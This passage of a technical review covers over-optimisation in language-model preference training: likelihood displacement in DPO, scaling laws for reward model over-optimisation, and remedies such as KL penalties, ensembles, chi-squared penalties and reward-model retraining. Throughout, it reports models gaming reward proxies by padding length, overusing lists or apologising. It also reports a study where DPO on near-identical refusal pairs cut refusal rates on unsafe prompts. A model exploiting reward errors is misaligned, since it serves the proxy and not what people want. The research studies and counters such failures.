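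They also offer an explanation at the level of single tokens. A language model's score for a token can be treated as an estimate $Q$ of the reward still to come (a different quantity from the matrix above). That estimate depends on the scores of all the possible next tokens, including ones that never appear in the data, through the formula

$$\beta \log \sum_{\text{next tokens}} e^{Q/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is small, the result is close to the largest score in the sum, so one overrated token can dominate it. Suppose three possible next tokens each have a true value of 1, but the model scores one at 1.5. The error raises the estimate by 0.20 when $\beta = 1$ and by 0.39 when $\beta = 0.1$. This greater sensitivity to errors would help explain why loosely regularised runs decline so early.

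Where the preference pairs don't determine what a model should learn, it seems to rely partly on simple features of the data, the best known of which is length. People often prefer longer answers, and earlier work found that DPO models' answers kept getting longer after quality had stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well answer length alone predicted the implicit reward of a model's own answers. It predicted best for the 1-billion-parameter model and for tightly regularised runs, which suggests that models rely more on length when they have little capacity or are kept close to the reference model. Verbosity is only one form of over-optimisation, since a length penalty changed the relation between drift and win rate but did not stop the win rate from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

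### Why preferred answers lose probability

During offline training, the probability of the preferred answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −90, and an update that changed these by +2 and −5 brought the DPO loss to 0.40 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the changes were −5 and −15 instead, the loss would be lower, at 0.31, even though the preferred answer would be about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

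Some of this is unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before preference training, which makes those answers resemble its own typical output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio of the preferred answers is then approximately

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

This quantity is zero at the start and negative once the two models differ, so almost any change to the model makes the preferred answers less likely on average. As this fall grew, win rates again rose at first, then declined once the fall was more than moderate.

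Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. They tested both in a very simple setting, where models had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. The models were first fine-tuned, and each DPO run then used one prompt and one preference. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and when it had fallen furthest, averaged over ten runs.

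| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

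The effect occurs here with one prompt and one-token answers, so explaining it does not require the causes proposed earlier: limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels what the two tokens' vectors have in common, so the move may raise a third token's score more than the score of either "No" or "Never".

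Suppose, for example, that tokens lie on a one-dimensional scale from agreement to disagreement, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the text vector towards agreement, because the difference between the two tokens is −1. One unit of movement changes the scores by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes 55 times more likely relative to "No".

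For longer answers, the important quantity is how similar the network's internal vectors are while it processes the two answers. Let $H_w$ be the sum of those vectors over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

and their theory predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. The derivation simplifies by treating the internal vectors as if training could adjust each one directly, so they checked it on real models. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred answers lost. With low-scoring groups they gained. Edit distance, which counts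 the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

Research on these hidden vectors continues: *ECHO* (2026) attributes a collapse of vocabulary during preference optimisation to offsets that they share.

### When displacement makes a model less safe

DPO usually improves scores on general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in most such training. Razin and colleagues looked for harm in training models to refuse unsafe requests, where good and bad answers are easy to separate. Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the training set, and a judge model labelled the answers. Refusals counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties.

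After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The models had refused most of the requests before training, and in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability from refusals in general to compliance, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes". The drop was not a trade of safety for helpfulness, because the training objective did not reward helpfulness.

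The starting model had written all the answers in these pairs, so training on a model's own output doesn't by itself prevent the problem. Two samples from one model are often nearly alike, and training on a preference between them teaches the model little about what to write instead. DPO caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals when it used pairs whose answers differed more. Those answers came from a varied set of models, and human raters had labelled the pairs.

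Filtering the dataset to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs preserved the benefit, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards probability on the preferred answer, also prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less. Filtering therefore discards at least 85% of the data in this setting, though computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. The models and the task were small, and the experiments date from 2024.

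### Signs that training should stop

If a moderate fall in the probability of preferred answers helps but a large one harms, developers need to know how far it can fall before it does harm. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this limit in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, using six settings for each. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs, and a private set of over 100,000. They measured quality by using a private reward model to compare the outputs for 433 prompts with those of competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

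The best models tended to be in the middle of the range, rather than at the top, for both the probability of preferred answers and the gap between preferred and rejected ones. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback with the 7-billion-parameter model, very wide gaps often coincided with falling quality after about 1,000 steps. Models that kept a higher probability for preferred answers did better on factual questions, while those with a somewhat lower probability gave more varied answers and, up to a point, did better on open-ended requests. One level is therefore unlikely to be best for all uses.

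Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is that the entropy of these tokens' probabilities stops rising and starts to fall. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the one from the preferred answer starts with a probability of 90%. As that probability falls to 50%, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If it falls further, to 10%, entropy returns to 0.47 bits because the other token now has a probability of 90%. In DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as quality.

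The hinge-loss runs showed the second sign. Their entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell, so the model sampled more often from the less likely tokens. Outputs became more random, which can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer.

Both signs take little compute to monitor, and they track quality more closely than the loss does. But Shi and colleagues found them by comparing curves from finished runs, and they leave developers to choose the threshold for stopping. They also measured quality with a reward model and did not check the turning points against human ratings.

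### Keeping the preferred answer likely

The most direct remedy is to penalise any fall in the preferred answer's probability. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts an extra term from the difference between the log-ratios:

$$\lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

The term is zero when the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the worked example, with $\lambda = 5$ for illustration, the update that lowered both answers would have a loss of 1.70 instead of 0.31. The update that raised the preferred answer would still have a loss of 0.40, which is now the lower of the two.

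The extra term discourages displacement of answers in the dataset, which is a narrower goal than preventing over-optimisation. Probability taken from rejected answers can still go to answers that nobody has judged. Shi and colleagues also found that making preferred answers too likely could make the model worse. They tested the related supervised fine-tuning term, which the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used, and found that it affected quality mainly by changing how likely the preferred answers were.

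### A stronger penalty on unfamiliar answers

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a better loss can avoid much of the over-optimisation that occurs when data is limited, because the KL penalty is too weak for answers the dataset barely covers. Their alternative adds the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

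If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times and the trained model gives it 10% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100,000 and its natural logarithm is 11.5. That answer adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the average ratio, so of the two penalties, only the one on the average ratio is likely to outweigh an inflated reward. Huang and colleagues also show that the average ratio measures how far a reward learned on the reference model's answers can mislead the trained model, which is a reason to choose this penalty over another strict one.

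The resulting method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of DPO. With $z$ as the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, it replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta(z_l + \log z_l)\big)$$

It also clips the difference inside the brackets to a fixed range. If rewards span 1 point and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model under the KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. The combined penalty limits this to around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

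The guarantee for $\chi$PO compares the trained model with any other model. If $C$ is the other model's average probability ratio to the reference model, $\chi$PO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ preference pairs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the other model's true reward. It can therefore match the best model that the data covers well, and it won't end up much worse than the reference model. DPO needs global coverage even when the data covers the best model well.

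The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a network able to represent the ideal model, and a bounded range of implicit rewards. It relies heavily on the last condition, because the new loss still depends only on differences within pairs and so does not determine the outcome in the three-answer example. If the unjudged answer had a probability of one in a million under the reference model and the trained model always gave it, then with $\beta = 0.1$ its implicit reward would be about 1.4 under DPO, an unremarkable value. Under $\chi$PO it would be about 100,000, far outside any sensible bound.

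The number of pairs needed also grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. For a range of 3 points, the formula contains a factor of about 160,000, so it's useful for comparing losses but not for deciding how much data to collect. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$, which a developer doesn't know, and choosing $\beta$ without knowing $C$ gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can offer this kind of guarantee when preferences don't reduce to a single score. Their experiments compare $\chi$PO with DPO only on summarising Reddit posts, so they can't show how well $\chi$PO works for general assistants.

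The theory also assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the dataset. This isn't true of Olmo 3's preference data, for example, whose answers came from a pool of 23 other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) aims, as its title indicates, for a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the distribution the answers came from.

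### Correcting several faults at once

Over-optimisation often occurs alongside wrong labels and a bias towards long answers. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-COV, which adds a correction for each of these three problems to the DPO loss.

To handle wrong labels, the loss includes an estimated error for each pair, with a penalty that keeps most of the errors at zero. This limits the influence of pairs that the model ranks very differently from the annotator. The weight on such a pair can approach 1 in DPO, but it can't exceed 0.7 with the setting Chen and colleagues chose for the combined method. To reduce length bias, the method lowers the loss on pairs whose preferred answer is longer, so training pushes the model less towards longer answers. To limit over-optimisation,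 it adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best model shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs, if the total label error stays small and the data covers the ideal model's answers. They also assume that the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. Huang and colleagues had already criticised convexity assumptions in earlier proofs for DPO with a fine-tuning term as unrealistic for large language models. They show that without convexity, the fine-tuning term can fail to give the protection that $\chi$PO has.

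The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr Gemma, on a public dataset of about 7,000 pairs. It measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Preview.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.92% |
| Plain DPO | 6.29% |
| Over-optimisation correction only | 5.50% |
| Label correction only | 7.04% |
| Length correction only | 7.30% |
| All three corrections | 7.61% |

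The correction for over-optimisation, used alone, did worse than plain DPO. Most of the combined method's gain could have come from the other two corrections, and the contribution of the over-optimisation term is unclear without a run that leaves out only that term. The margin between all three corrections and the length correction alone is 0.31 points, or two to three prompts on a benchmark the size of AlpacaEval 2. The table reports only final models, so it doesn't show whether DPO-COV delays or prevents a decline during longer training.

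*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* uses controlled experiments to identify a separate preference model as a key reason why iterative DPO beats offline DPO. Its offline method, DP3O, therefore first fits a preference model and then trains the language model to reproduce the preference model's judgements. On chat and other tasks, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. However, the developer again has to train a separate model to judge answers, a step that DPO was designed to remove.

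## How a fixed reward model is over-optimised

A separate reward model can also be wrong. Sampling new answers during training helps to correct a new kind of mistake only if the reward model gives that mistake a low score. If the reward model stays fixed during training, its errors stay fixed too, and each update makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

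### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

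The experiments used PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, but increasing $n$ still optimises the proxy harder. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using natural logarithms, or about 6 for 1,000 answers.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 sampled answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Results on a single prompt are erratic, and on this one the gold score recovered when $n$, the number of sampled answers, was much larger. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell smoothly as $n$ increased.

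### Where the gold reward peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold reward to zero. Under PPO, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

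$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The gold reward returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times the value of $d$ at the peak. The KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table shows the curve for $\alpha = 0.5$ and two illustrative values of $\beta$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.2$ | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.15$ |
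|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 (peak) | 1.23 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 0.34 | 1.55 (peak) |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 15 | 225 | −0.62 | 1.41 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter barely changes the curve early in training, but it moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106. A larger reward model has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for proxy reward models of every size, but $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count.

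With a 12-million-parameter proxy, training on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the coefficients did not change in a clear pattern with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons left it unchanged.

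The size of the language model mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models over-optimised sooner in DPO. The two results are compatible because the language model in DPO also supplies the reward, so enlarging it also enlarges the reward model.

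The formula for PPO can't be right for very small drift, because its slope at zero is infinite. The formula for best-of-$n$, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, passed a stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because PPO drifts much further than best-of-$n$ for the same gain in proxy score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

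The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, so the study measures only the gap between two reward models. It does not examine answers that look good to a human judge but are not.

### Noise, unfamiliar answers and spurious features

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward on its own. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for high gold reward and partly for high noise. On average, the gold reward rises by a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the total variance. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, that share is two-thirds however hard one optimises, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

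Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that reward models can disagree sharply about such answers. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seed, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size. At 3 billion parameters, the reward models had similar accuracy on held-out preferences between summaries, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. RLHF widened the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be under optimisation.

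The other cause is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data but doesn't cause it. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length, and the language model can then raise its score by padding. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After RLHF, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

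More recent reward models have the same weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues' untidy data results left open: how much optimisation can a given number of comparisons support? They prove that the average gain in gold reward over the starting model, $\Delta$, satisfies

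$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the model may drift, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers. The analysis assumes a large stock of possible answers, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward. A random fraction $p$ of these answers is suitable for each prompt, so $p$ roughly measures how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another.

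The proof has two halves. The first concerns drift. The starting model chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its answer behaves like a random draw, and very high rewards are exponentially rare. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much a model can raise an average by moving a distance $K$ from such a starting point. For every $t > 0$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

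The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half concerns data. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contains no information about how good any other answer would be for that prompt, so choosing one gives no improvement on average. Even a method that uses the comparisons perfectly can therefore do no better than the best suitable answer in them. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean, which is why the bound contains the logarithm of $M$.

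Logarithms grow slowly, and the square root slows them further. With $p = 1$ and no limit on drift, the ceiling is as follows.

| Comparisons | $\log(1 + 2M)$ | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2$\sigma$ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7$\sigma$ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2$\sigma$ |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.6$\sigma$ |

Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Raising it by another quarter would take more than 500 million comparisons. More data helps more when comparisons transfer poorly between prompts. With $p = 0.01$, the same hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by about 45%. The middle column gives the KL budget beyond which further drift can't raise the ceiling. A developer should therefore let the budget grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

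The bound holds however the developer fits the proxy, because the proof lets the language model use the comparisons directly. Under the theoretical model's assumptions, it therefore limits DPO on a fixed dataset just as much as online RL against a reward model trained on the same pairs. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and proxy that come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when both the budget and the data are large, so the bound is tight to within that factor in this case.

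If a proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data, optimising it harder never lowers the average gold reward, which levels off instead. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a proxy that is overconfident about some answers, as real reward models are about unfamiliar ones.

Two assumptions limit the result. The first is that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about their rewards, which rules out a process where earlier labels improve the model and the improved model writes the next answers to compare. The second is that rewards are independent, so knowing that one answer is good doesn't help predict whether a similar one is, whereas a real reward model generalises from one to the other.

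Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model from Nvidia as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

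For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak grew almost exactly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). A fit to $\log M$ was nearly as good (0.990), while fits to $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803) and $M$ (0.571) were much worse. When random choice noise flipped about a third of the labels, $R^2$ for the two smaller proxies fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and $\log M$ fitted marginally better for the smallest. These results are convincing evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence that the square root belongs in the formula.

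They also involved no online RL. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling and policy tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of answers by the exponential of their proxy scores. Tilting approximates the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, so it avoids the extra KL divergence that real training adds. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the KL budgets in the table are probably much too small for an RL run.

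### Penalising drift

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, it acted like early stopping. A larger penalty made the model settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

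The penalty discourages good drift as well as bad, because it depends on how unusual an answer is, regardless of whether its score is accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the model to move away from its starting point wherever the reward is trustworthy. In their experiments, a better reward model gave a higher reward for the same drift, so they treat penalising drift and improving the reward model as complementary.

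Some algorithms instead limit how fast the language model changes. PPO does this by clipping on each batch, which Gao and colleagues found seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why. The algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) penalises departures from a moving average of the model's recent parameters. This sets no fixed limit on the total change, so the reward model must stay accurate as the language model changes. The algorithm updates the reward model continuously.

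### Averaging several reward models

If reward models disagree about unfamiliar answers, combining several should expose the errors of any one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presented this as an effective remedy, using a synthetic gold model as Gao and colleagues did. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on human preference data and were less optimistic.

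Ensembles helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-$n$ summarisation with 3-billion-parameter reward models, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the fine-tuned starting model in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. In RLHF, the gold reward fell least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs. However, the gold model used to score these tests was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, showed more over-optimisation.

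Ensembles did not protect against errors that all their members shared. The rise in list-format answers and the doubling of summary length both occurred when an ensemble scored the outputs. All five reward models had learned to favour these features from the same preference data, and all five extrapolated in the same direction. An ensemble's members may therefore agree closely on a wrong score, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

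Later work supports the cautious view. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K maths problems using the judgements of several language models. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it continued to rise while the share of correct answers fell. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of training worked no better than using the latest one alone. Ensembles improved markedly when the reward models were about twice as large, at 160 million parameters.

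Chen and colleagues object that ensembles need a lot of compute and have no guarantee. For RLHF, they instead train a single reward model to be cautious. The training objective penalises any reward function under which the best available language model scores much higher than a baseline, which lowers the scores of answers the baseline rarely gives. They prove that this method is equivalent to DPO-COV. Their experiments used DPO-COV, so they don't show how well the cautious reward model holds up under online RL.

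### New comparisons of the latest answers

Retraining addresses the cause of the decline more directly, because it trains the reward model on the answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.2$, a single run to $d = 12.2$ ends with no gain, while four stages would end with a gain of 3.4. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. Retraining does not reduce the constant loss to noise.

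Wolf and colleagues tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labelled pairs. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

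Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though part of its advantage comes from having four times as much data by the end. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round's reward model, with no more data. Fresh comparisons are therefore more useful than old ones, at least with reward models this small.

The language model's starting point in each round mattered just as much. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each time was safest. When training continued from the previous round's model, the damage carried over, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy. Gao and colleagues also assume this kind of continuation in their prediction, but with stages short enough to stop before the gold reward declines. Wolf and colleagues'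 rounds were long enough to over-optimise the first reward model badly, and a better reward model couldn't repair the damage.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model after every 64 comparisons. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their baseline, which they call "offline RLHF", is online RL against a frozen reward model.

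Continuous updating did much better than the baseline, and choosing the comparisons carefully helped further. The best version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates which answer would win a comparison. It generates 16 answers to a prompt and gets a judgement on the pair for which the networks' estimates differ most. For a question about a comment's sentiment, it chose "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair gave the same verdict in slightly different words. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version matched the fixed reward model trained on 200,000.

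That result fits Aouad and colleagues' theory, whose ceiling applies only when the pairs are chosen without using knowledge of the rewards. The theory also shows how a modest gain in quality can appear as a tenfold saving in data. With $p = 1$, going from 20,000 to 200,000 blindly chosen comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 10%. Asghari and colleagues' projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons extrapolates well beyond their data. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final models, so the tests could not detect whether the models exploited its errors.

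Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse, even though fresh comparisons keep their reward signal up to date. In their update, the signal for an answer is its estimated chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. An answer with an 80% chance gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Adding a small positive amount to both signals prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. If the amount were 0.05, the signals would be +0.35 and −0.25, so the update would raise the probability of good answers more strongly than it lowers the probability of bad ones. The supervised term that some developers add to DPO has a similar effect.

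### Refreshing the reward model without new judgements

New comparisons cost money, so several groups have tried to keep the reward model current without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model is more likely to produce. This method significantly outperformed baseline methods in summarisation and chat. The gain is consistent with the "no new information" argument, since retraining only concentrates the reward model's limited accuracy on the kinds of answer that the language model now gives. Reweighting can't help with kinds of answer that are missing from the old data.

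Examples written by people can serve the same purpose. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a reward model to distinguish human demonstrations from the language model's answers, using 4,000 demonstrations and Qwen2.5-3B. When the reward model was frozen, the language model exploited answer length, which had distinguished its early answers from the human ones. Refitting the reward model to recent answers removed this incentive once length no longer separated the two. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained with refitting scored 85.8% against the Instruct version of Qwen, while the model trained with a frozen reward model scored 58.1%. The benefit depended on which features the reward model could use.

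Other methods use signals from the models themselves. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the language model's internal activations, which differed between over-optimised and normal answers. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts newly generated answers into good and bad by its own scores, discards the ambiguous ones and trains on the rest. This may refine a reward model whose scores are already roughly right. But a reward model that confidently overrates apologies would put apologetic answers in the good group, and training on them would reinforce the error.

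### Replacing the reward model with a check

A verifiable reward avoids the errors of a learned reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the judges' scores could diverge from the true accuracy because the judges only estimated whether an answer was right. An automatic check would have measured accuracy directly, so the language model would have had no such gap to exploit on those problems.

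The check is still a proxy for whatever else the developer wants. A program that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. An exact reward also doesn't guarantee stable training. In some of Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, the model collapsed into giving very short answers.

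## What controlled comparisons of offline and online training show

Over-optimisation affects models trained on fixed datasets as well as models trained against fixed reward models, so its occurrence doesn't favour either approach. Several groups have tested which approach produces the better model from the same set of ranked answers.

### The same loss with different answers

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the IPO loss both offline and online. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured quality with a large model instead of human judges. They trained this gold preference model, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then used it to relabel every pair in the original dataset, and both approaches started from the relabelled pairs.

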